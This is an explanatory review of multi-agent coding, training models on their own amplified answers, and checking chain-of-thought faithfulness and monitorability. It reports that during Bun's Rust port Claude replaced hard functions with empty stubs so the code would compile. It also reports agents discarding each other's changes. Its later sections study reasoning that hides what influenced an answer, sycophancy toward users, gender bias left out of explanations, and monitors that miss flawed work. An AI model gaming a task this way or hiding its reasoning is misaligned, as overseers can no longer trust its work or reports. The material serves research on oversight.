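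Before translating anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide. A workflow then produced a second document specifying how long each piece of stored data should stay in memory. Every translating agent followed both documents, which settled many decisions the agents might otherwise have made differently. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

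The work then went through several stages, each with its own list of small jobs.

| Stage | One job | What revealed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One source file | Comparison with the original and the two guides |
| Compiling | The errors in one crate, a unit that Rust compiles separately | The compiler, which found about 16,000 errors |
| First runs | The crashes of one Bun command | Running the command |
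| Testing | One failing test file | Bun's existing tests |

For each job, one agent made the change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning. In one case they found that the new code would free memory that another part of the program was still using, although the code compiled without errors.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and most of the remaining time went into making it compile and pass the tests. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that all of them passed before he merged the new code.

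The agents still got in each other's way. Within two minutes of the full start, some of them ran commands that set aside or discarded changes in the folder they all shared. Bun was too large to give each agent its own copy, so Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies, with 16 agents in each. When he wanted all the code to compile, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty ones, which compiled but defeated the purpose of the job. He added a rule for the reviewers to reject code that needed a paragraph of comments to justify a workaround.

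By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it. In one case, a handover failed even though the agent had written down what remained to be done. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the original block size was 2,048. The translated code used 64, with a comment that a later phase should insert the proper value. No later phase did, and real projects hit the lower limit. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Several reviewers running the same model could easily all miss the same mistake of this kind.

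Sumner says Claude Code has run on the new version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a version number Bun hadn't yet released, which supports this.

The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He doesn't report a run with a single agent, so the port doesn't show that 64 agents write better code than one. Speed was a stronger argument for dividing the work. Sixty-four agents working for 11 days make 704 agent-days, so one agent at the same pace would have needed almost two years.

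Few software projects are this easy to divide. The old program showed what each file should do, and the compiler and tests listed the remaining problems. Yan similarly argues that other showcase projects, in which many agents built a web browser or a C compiler, had a simple criterion of success that a program could check, while most software also depends on human taste.

### Adding more coding agents

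Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents while keeping the prompts and roles the same. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's classic book on software projects, which warns that adding people can reduce a team's productivity. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, running on an older model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built eight small web applications, such as a shop and a library catalogue.

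For most of the applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which the researchers call the empirical optimum. But the total number of tokens rose as agents were added, and the researchers didn't report whether larger teams in this experiment built better applications or finished sooner.

The team size with the lowest average token use per agent isn't necessarily the best. Suppose, hypothetically, that n agents use a total of 64 + 5n + n² thousand tokens, where the n² term is for coordination. One agent uses 70,000 tokens, eight use 168,000 (21,000 each), and sixteen use 400,000 (25,000 each). The average is lowest at eight agents, but they use 2.4 times as many tokens as one agent would for the same job. Beyond eight, each extra agent adds more tokens than the current average per agent. Whether eight agents are better than one depends on speed and quality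 as well.

A second experiment compared a new design with Claude Code on five applications, and both used an even older Moonshot model. In the new design, a coordinator assigns work to specialists, orders the steps that depend on each other, and combines the results. All the applications used the same web framework and database, which removed some choices that could have conflicted. The coordinated team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, with nearly the same average number of tokens (7,437 and 7,280).

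This is closer to an equal-compute comparison than any of the company accounts, but the evidence is weak. Most of the lead comes from two of the five applications. One of the token counts can't be right, because it would mean Claude Code wrote 1,070 lines of working code with 1,174 tokens, prompts included. Excluding that application, the team still used only about 2% more tokens. Wu and colleagues also report a much larger lead, 84% against 51%, over MetaGPT, an older framework that assigns roles to agents, but their team used four times as many tokens in that comparison.

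The applications were also small, at about 7,400 tokens each. The whole job would fit many times over into a current model's context window, so there was little need to divide it.

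## Training a model on its own amplified answers

Amplifying a model with subagents, voting or a long chain of thought takes as much compute on the thousandth question as on the first. With distillation, a developer could avoid much of this repeated computation by generating the amplified answers once and training the model on them. The next round of amplification would then start from a model that can answer in one attempt questions that used to take many.

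Training a model on its own amplified answers works only if those answers are better than the ones the model gives by itself and something stops errors from accumulating. A model that has learned a wrong answer will repeat it when it serves as a helper in the next round, and the mistake can spread to every question that depends on it. A trusted person, an answer key, a program that tests the result, or agreement among many attempts can help prevent this. Training methods differ mainly in which of these they rely on.

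### Five puzzles with a known solution

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems. In each one, the model, M, receives a set of facts and answers questions about them. It has to find:

- where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items
- the value of a variable in a list of assignments that refer to one another
- the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern
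- the distance between two points in a directed network
- the label of the tree that a point belongs to, in a collection of separate trees

For the shuffle, the hand-written program H halves the number of repetitions. To follow an item through 13 shuffles, it queries M for the item's position after 6, then queries M again for where an item in that position will be after another 6. It looks up the last shuffle in the list of facts.

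At first H can do only two or three shuffles, using the facts alone. Once M has learned those, H can use M to do 4 to 7. After M learns those too, H can use it to do 8 to 15, and two more stages raise the limit to 63. M trains while the procedure it imitates is still improving. To keep training stable, the copy of M that answers subquestions is an average of its recent versions, and the puzzles get larger only when M predicts at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

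The model trained by iterated amplification learned all five tasks. In the worst case it needed modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. But it needed far less expert help, because learning to split these questions took much less data than learning to answer them. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations with the expert, depending on the task.

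M was always less accurate than the procedure it was imitating. That procedure, in turn, was slightly less accurate than M was on questions one level simpler, because it needed several of M's answers to be right at once. A simple model shows how this could become serious. Suppose that each question depends on two subquestions and that M fails to learn a correct answer with probability δ. After n levels, its accuracy is

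(1 − δ)^(2ⁿ − 1).

The exponent is the number of people in the team that M stands in for after n rounds. If δ is 0.1%, M gets 97% of questions right after five levels, but only 36% after ten. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that errors are independent and that M stops improving on simple questions. In the experiment, M kept training on simple questions while it learned the harder ones.

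H also limited the effect of M's errors. It looked up basic facts instead of relying on M for them, and it returned a question mark when M's answers were inconsistent. In the network task, H considered both M's suggestion for the next point on a route and an alternative, sometimes a random neighbour. It checked which of the two were connected to the starting point and, if both were, used M's distance estimates to choose between them.

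These safeguards were possible because somebody already knew how to solve the puzzles. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. The training questions also have to cover every subquestion that H might ask, which was easy to arrange for the puzzles. For a real task, the designer would have to work out what to include.

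### Human feedback on parts of a book

OpenAI then tried a related method on a task with no formula for the right answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books. The books were mostly novels and averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

A program cuts each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises every passage. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time and has the model summarise the joined text. It repeats this until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of combining. Each call also includes as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit, to give the model context from earlier in the story.

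People wrote example summaries for individual steps, and the model learned to imitate them. People then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and a second model learned to predict which summary they would prefer. Reinforcement learning trained the first model to write summaries that the second model scored highly.

Splitting the task made this practical. A person needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write the summary, while a single step in the tree took less than a fiftieth of that time. The researchers estimated that the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

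This saving depended on people judging each summary only against the text the model had received, which might itself be a set of faulty summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model, given too little of the chapter, wrote that he was asking for "her hand in marriage". A summary one level up could repeat this error and still be rated highly. Wu and colleagues wanted people to check the original text too, but the model's short context window made that impractical.

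In testing, the system summarized 40 popular books published in 2020. Human raters gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5, but on average the summaries were much worse than those written by people. The model's book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single step, since they contained the errors from every level.

Training on the higher levels of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on whole trees, and further training on whole trees made the largest model worse. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the text being summarised was incoherent. Errors in the lowest-level summaries therefore made human feedback on the higher levels less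 reliable.

The fixed split also left out information about what the summaries were for. When the researchers added a question about the book to every prompt in the tree, the final text contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions by their own grading, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, but they left out the final distillation, which would have trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step. That would have required a much larger context window and would have saved little computation because most of the work was at the bottom of the tree.

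### Learning from chains that reach the right answer

A chain of thought also produces answers better than the model's direct ones, so developers can train on those instead. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with a collection of questions whose answers they knew:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
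2. Keep the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write a chain that leads there.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the successful chains, leaving out the hints.
5. Repeat with the improved model until accuracy stops rising.

Without the third step, the loop eventually stalls because questions that the model never solves contribute no training data. This can be seen in the formula for the direction in which training moves the weights. If x is a question, y its known answer, and r̂ and ŷ the chain and answer that the model wrote, it is approximately the sum over all questions of the average value of

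1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x).

The first factor is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer has no effect. The second factor is the change to the weights that would make the model more likely to write the same chain and answer again.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, STaR reached 72.5%. This was 12.5 points higher than the same model trained to answer directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, while a model trained on answers alone got 76.3%.

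The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can get through. Suppose a model can reason its way to half the answers and guesses at the rest. If each question has five options, about a fifth of the guesses will be right, so about a sixth of the chains that pass the filter will end in a lucky guess. Training on successes may also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), which used STaR as a baseline, reports that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

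### Voting without an answer key

An answer key isn't always available. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced voting on several chains, suggested training a model on the winning answers so that it could become more accurate in a single attempt.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tried this with a model of 540 billion parameters. The model wrote many chains for each question, and the researchers trained it on chains whose answers had strong support in the vote. Neither the selection nor the training used the correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, and accuracy on three other sets of questions rose by four to five points. The GSM8K scores before and after training both used voting, so training improved accuracy beyond what voting alone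 achieved.

Voting filters out wrong answers less reliably than an answer key does. If most of the model's chains make the same mistake, the vote selects the wrong answer, as it did on the hard checkers moves, and training then reinforces it. Whichever answer is selected, the chains will agree more after training, so another vote on the same question will add little. To keep improving, the model needs new questions on which its chains still disagree, and the majority has to be right on most of them.

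### Reinforcement learning on results

The training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 extends the same idea with reinforcement learning. The model writes many long chains of thought, and a program rewards those that end in a good result, such as the correct number or code that passes its tests. This is outcome supervision, so no one has to judge the steps.

R1's training used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm calculates its advantage as

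Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and, unlike STaR's filter, also uses the wrong ones, by making them less likely.

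But if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, they have the same reward, and there is no advantage to learn from. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Each attempt takes little enough compute that success can be rare. In a January 2025 comment on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern used the example of 1,000 attempts that produce a single useful chain. Demanding a formally correct proof from the start might leave none, so Gwern suggested first rewarding any route to the right answer and tightening the standard later.

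### Whether reasoning models are iterated amplification

In the same discussion, Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a model like OpenAI's o1 is to produce training data for the next one. When o1 solves a problem, OpenAI could remove the dead ends from its chain of thought and train a successor on the cleaned-up version. The successor would have better intuitions and could solve harder problems, whose solutions would train the model after that. This is the same kind of bootstrapping as in iterated amplification, though Gwern was inferring OpenAI's methods from public information.

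Both approaches also resemble expert iteration, which was used to train AlphaGo Zero and helped inspire STaR. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What improves on a direct answer | What decides which answers are good | What the model learns to write | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Subquestions to copies of the model | How H splits questions and combines answers | The answer alone | H can't find useful subquestions, or learning errors cancel the gain |
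| Book summaries | A tree of shorter summaries | People's judgement of each step | One summary in the tree | Lower summaries omit or distort too much |
| STaR | A chain of thought, sometimes with a hint | An answer key | The chain and the answer | The model fails even with the hint |
| Training on votes | Many chains and a vote | Agreement among the chains | A chain and the answer | The chains already agree, or most are wrong |
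| Reinforcement learning on results | Many attempts at a long chain | An answer key or a test | The chain and the answer | No attempt succeeds, or nobody can check the result |

Reasoning models trained on checkable results are closer to expert iteration than to iterated amplification, because they have an external objective and iterated amplification doesn't. This difference matters most on tasks that can't be checked automatically, which iterated amplification was proposed to handle. One person who replied to Gwern asked where the feedback would come from for a book summary or a proof written in ordinary English. They also argued that the training can't go far beyond problems people can already solve, because somebody has to write the questions and answers.

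That argument is too strong for formal mathematics, where a program can verify a proof that no person has found, but it is more convincing elsewhere. In January 2025, Gwern also expected the approach to level off where no reliable check exists, and pointed out that even a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. But Gwern thought a more general skill learned from maths and code might still carry over to other tasks.

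In iterated amplification, H sees every intermediate answer, while an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. One participant in the discussion said that o1 had reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every problem it tried from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. A program that checked only the final answers would have rewarded those attempts. The post first described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as process supervision, but its author later withdrew that description.

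The training methods also teach the model different skills. In Christiano's scheme, M learns to answer without the subquestions, so in the next round a single call to M can replace a whole tree of earlier work. STaR and outcome-based reinforcement learning teach the model to write better chains of thought, but it still has to write one out for every question. Gwern suggested rewarding shorter and shorter chains once the model can solve a problem, which would bring the method closer to distillation.

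Training on votes is the chain-of-thought method in the table most like iterated amplification, because the amplified procedure produces the answers the model is trained on. However, voting selects the answer the model gives most often, while iterated amplification relies on a person's judgement of how the parts of a task fit together.

### Training a model to decompose

Models can also learn to split tasks. Untrained models in the systems described earlier often lacked this skill. Zhang and colleagues' small recursive model learned it by imitating a much larger model. In *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 models learned from their own decompositions.

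They began with a problem in conversations where the model has to use several tools over many turns. Qwen3-8B wrote long chains in which it kept reconsidering its answer but hardly ever divided the task into parts. Xu and colleagues call this lazy reasoning. Their remedy has two stages, and the first builds training examples as follows:

1. The model receives a request, the available tools and a reference solution, and writes a list of subtasks. The program discards the list if it has the wrong number of subtasks.
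2. The model works on each subtask separately, writing its reasoning and calling the tools. If one subtask depends on another, it also receives the earlier result.
3. The program joins the subtasks, reasoning and tool calls into one continuous text, and keeps it if it agrees with the reference solution.
4. The model trains on about 40,000 of these texts, without seeing the reference solutions.

Explicit decomposition produces the training examples, but the trained model does the whole task in a single chain of thought. Unlike M in iterated amplification, it also learns to write out the subtasks.

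The second stage is reinforcement learning, which at first provided little training signal. After the first stage, the model's attempts at a question were so alike that they earned almost the same reward, so GRPO's advantages were close to zero. In such cases, Xu and colleagues added a bonus for words the model was uncertain about, to encourage it to explore.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's results in per cent. The first test, part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, consists of multi-turn conversations. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

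| Training | Multi-turn tool use | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GRPO alone | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Decomposed examples | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| Decomposed examples, then GRPO | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Decomposed examples, then GRPO with the bonus | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Reinforcement learning alone made little difference or did harm, but it worked well after the model had learned to decompose tasks. This fits the requirement that some attempts must succeed for reinforcement learning to work. The bonus had mixed effects, and most of the improvement came without it. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to other tasks. On ACEBench, a tool-use test, the full method raised the score from 65.9% to 75.2%.

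xLAM2-8B, a model of the same size that specialises in tool use, scored 69.1% on the multi-turn test without learning to decompose. This was higher than any version in the table, but the model scored only 42.4% on τ-bench.

The gains also relied on correct reference solutions. Xu and colleagues varied what the model received when it wrote its subtasks, then trained a model on the resulting examples and tested it on τ-bench. Qwen3-8B scored 29.0% before training. After training, it scored 37.1% if the examples were written with a correct solution and some worked decompositions, and 20.3% if they were written with neither. Xu and colleagues also replaced the correct solutions with ones written by Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, which they describe as a practical alternative for tasks without an answer key. Nearly as many decompositions succeeded as with correct solutions, but the trained model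 scored 29.6%, almost the same as before training.

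## Checking the reasoning

When a task has no answer key, someone has to judge the work itself. Amplification schemes used small steps partly because a person who can't tell whether a long argument is sound may still be able to judge each step.

Process supervision checks or rewards each step, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Suppose a model works out ((7×8)+(12×5))−(9×4) by writing that 7×8 is 54 and 12×5 is 62, adding these to get 116, and subtracting 36. It gets the right answer, 80, because its two mistakes cancel out. A program that compares the result with an answer key would reward this, but anyone who checked the steps would find both mistakes.

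Process supervision assumes that judging each step correctly is enough to judge the whole correctly, and that the written steps produced the answer. If a model reaches an answer first and then writes a plausible justification, we learn little about how it got there by checking the justification.

### Judging one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested with people whether judgements about steps add up. The arguments were about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert, and the procedure, factored evaluation, went as follows:

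1. An expert reads a whole review and writes a true or false claim about it. The expert has to be at least 90% sure which of the two it is.
2. The expert supports the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review.
3. Another expert adds quotes that count against each step.
4. Each judge sees a single step and estimates how likely its conclusion is, from 0 to 100%. A judge who sees the main claim and its subclaims assumes that the subclaims are true.
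5. The main claim passes only if every step passes.

At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the argument also included subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile and comparing it with a threshold. It chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

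| Depth | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. The procedure did better at depths 1 and 2, but even at depth 2 it rejected more than half of the true claims. The results at depths 1 and 2 differed by only one or two claims, and Ought doesn't treat the difference as significant.

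The results also depended heavily on how Ought combined the estimates, because judges of the same step often disagreed. The best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which in practice is the most sceptical judge's estimate. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the procedure accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

Some claims were hard to judge because the judges couldn't see the full text. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes included "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and a judge who reads only these may well picture teenagers. The full review made clear that the characters were immature adults; one, for instance, had graduated from college. But this evidence was scattered through the review, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters.

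True claims had a similar problem. A reviewer can make it obvious over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, so no short quote shows it. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to 8.

Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases and hoped that a tree of depth 5 would work for a wider range of claims. But requiring every step to pass rejects a larger share of sound arguments as the tree grows. Suppose judges were far more reliable than those in this experiment and wrongly rejected a sound step only 1% of the time, independently of the other steps. A sound argument with four steps would then pass 96% of the time. If every claim has three subclaims, a tree of depth 5 has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and a sound argument of that size would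 pass only 30% of the time.

Ought called the work exploratory and listed its weaknesses. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and had instructions to pick claims that suited a tree of depth 2. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read than those at depth 1. No group of judges read the complete argument, so we can't tell how much accuracy Ought lost by splitting it up.

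### Whether the written steps produced the answer

With a language model, there is the further question of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Nobody can simply look this up, so researchers change something and see how the answer responds. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for a plain chain of thought, for subquestions in one context and for subquestions in separate contexts. They used four tests:

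- **Truncation:** They cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer at once. If it already gives its final answer after the first few steps, it may not have needed the rest.
- **Planted mistakes:** They put an error into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.
- **Suggested answer:** The user names a wrong option as probably correct. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the suggestion, the reasoning has left out something that mattered.
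- **Always A:** In every worked example in the prompt, the correct option is A.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change, suggested answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
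| Accuracy change, always A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Separate contexts did best on every faithfulness test, but their ordinary accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought. When the question suggested a misleading answer, separate contexts were more accurate, at about 73% compared with about 65% for chain of thought. These two figures are ordinary accuracy minus the drop caused by the suggested answer.

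Naming subquestions and separating contexts seem to have different effects. Most of the increase in sensitivity to planted mistakes appeared once the model named subquestions, even in one context. A subquestion that copies an earlier result makes the later work depend on that result. But naming subquestions in one context also made the model more susceptible to the suggested answer, and only separate contexts reduced this susceptibility. The methods differed little on the test with option A.

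The result about planted mistakes is the hardest of these to interpret. A model that points out the error and corrects it will keep its original answer, which counts as a sign of unfaithfulness in this test even though the model's reasoning may be perfectly faithful. A model that sees the whole question is more likely to recover from the error than a subagent that sees only one piece. Part of the apparent gain in faithfulness from decomposition may therefore come from a reduced ability to correct mistakes.

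Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave a model questions from users who first described their own opinions. When the model answered subquestions in separate contexts, 14.7% of its answers disagreed with the user, compared with 4.7% when it used a chain of thought. A model that ignored the user would disagree half the time. The researchers didn't consider the difference clear evidence that using separate contexts was more faithful. In its chains of thought, the model openly discussed what the user would want to hear, so the influence wasn't hidden. Separate contexts probably did better only because the subquestions didn't convey the user's views.

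Two of the four question sets had only two options per question, which the researchers think probably skewed the results, especially for the suggested answer.

### How a bias can survive in the questions

Separate contexts can hide a user's hint or an applicant's gender from the subagents, but the orchestrator still has the full input when it generates their questions.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, by Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), includes an example from earlier research. GPT-3.5 had to choose a nurse from two candidates, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. It preferred the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70% of runs. It never gave gender as a reason. In one explanation it praised the younger candidate's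 problem-solving, and in another the older candidate's experience.

Suppose an orchestrator handles this choice, and it writes a subquestion about how important problem-solving is for a nurse when the younger candidate is a woman, but about how important experience is when the older candidate is a woman. Every subagent can answer honestly without being told anyone's gender. Gender would still decide the outcome, but someone who checked each answer would find nothing wrong. To find the bias, they would have to run both versions of the question and compare the orchestrator's subquestions.

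Luo and colleagues also built their own version of the method with separate contexts and tested it on newer open models, using 100 questions designed to bring out social biases. For each piece of information in a question, they measured how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the model cited it as a reason in its explanations. If the explanations are faithful, the two measures should be correlated. Separate contexts raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Google's Gemma-4-12B. These changes are small, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

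They also measured how well an explanation helps another model predict the answer to an altered question. By this measure, separate contexts helped the two Qwen models slightly and made Gemma worse.

In the nurse example, the explanation left out something that influenced the answer. Luo and colleagues counted 12 pieces of information that affected Qwen3.5-27B's ordinary answers much more than its explanations suggested. Using separate contexts didn't lower that number, but their own method halved it. They ask the model for an answer and an explanation, delete from the question whatever the explanation didn't count as a reason, and ask again in a fresh context. If the model didn't mention gender, it has to choose again without knowing it.

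This remedy removes the information before anyone writes subquestions, so the two methods can be combined. For both Qwen models, the combination gave the highest correlations, 0.89 and 0.84. The remedy still depends on a second model to recognise what the explanation relied on. It also works less well if the explanations vary from run to run, as they did for Qwen3.5-9B, because the program deletes different things each time. It changes the model's answer to fit the explanation, which is useful for removing a bias but doesn't reveal how the model reached its first answer.

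### Reasoning models

The 2023 experiment used a model prompted to reason. Models trained to reason at length might depend more on what they write, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 preprint, supports this to some extent. It tested how much 16 recent models' answers depended on individual written steps. Dependence was below 18% for general-purpose models and higher for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. But one of the tasks was to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. A large model can do this without writing any steps, so low dependence there isn't surprising.

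*RFEval* (2026), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, since training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require the chain to be coherent. The study altered models' reasoning and checked whether the rest of the response followed from the alteration. In tasks with a single right answer, models often corrected the altered step without mentioning it. Such corrections raise accuracy but lower faithfulness, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check the steps.

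Even the same test on the same model can give very different figures. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where one had influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8%. It gives three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and its judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. In both studies, R1 often failed to mention a hint that had influenced its answer, but the rate depends too much on the test to serve as a general measure of how honest its reasoning is.

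### What a monitor needs

A chain of thought can serve many purposes without being a complete account of how the model reached its answer. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, only has to find out whether the model is doing something it shouldn't. In the port of Bun, for example, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty ones so that the code would compile. If an agent writes in its chain that it is about to do this, a monitor can stop it, even if the chain leaves out nearly everything else that influenced the agent. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a chain lets a monitor detect such behavior.

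Monitorability requires less than full faithfulness, but it also depends on how capable the monitor is. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example of a monitor that failed despite having everything it needed. They had DeepSeek-14B analyse pieces of code for security flaws, then asked three OpenAI models to judge each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%.

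In one case, the model claimed that a null character in the middle of a text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The judges unanimously accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected the analysis. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the same null character, so the copy fits.

Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the judges recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. With stricter instructions, they rejected nearly everything. Two people with the same materials agreed with each other much more than the judges agreed with either of them. These results count against the idea that a weaker judge can check an expert's steps, although the judges were older models and a stronger one might do better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the value of seeing the reasoning varied a lot with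 the strength of the reader.

Li, Ma and colleagues also tested whether the model's stated reasoning was connected to its answers. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the reasoning was faithful. The study provides stronger evidence that the monitor was weak.

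In their other case, by contrast, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that changed because of an appeal to authority from answers that didn't, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact cause. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists that comparison as one of five conditions for useful monitoring. For each condition, it proposes something that developers should publish or let outsiders check.

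| Condition | Evidence a developer could provide |
|---|---|
| The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw chains and relevant design details for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the chain | A score for how easy it is to follow |
| The chain reflects the actual computation | Results from a range of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
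| The chain tells the monitor more than the model's actions do | The difference in the monitor's performance with and without the chain |

The third condition is stricter than necessary if it means faithfulness in every respect. The agent that empties out functions, for example, only has to be open about doing that. The first condition matters more for the future. If a problem needs more steps than a transformer can do in one pass, the model has to write down some intermediate results, which a monitor can read. The more a model can do without writing, the less a monitor can rely on seeing these results. According to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed that a leading model reasons entirely in internal states, but leading models increasingly manage with less written reasoning.

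In a comparison of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, at least one of the three had reported on each of the five conditions, but none had reported on all of them. The developers mostly run their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results or compare companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on adversarial tests. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still finds the chain of thought legible and informative.

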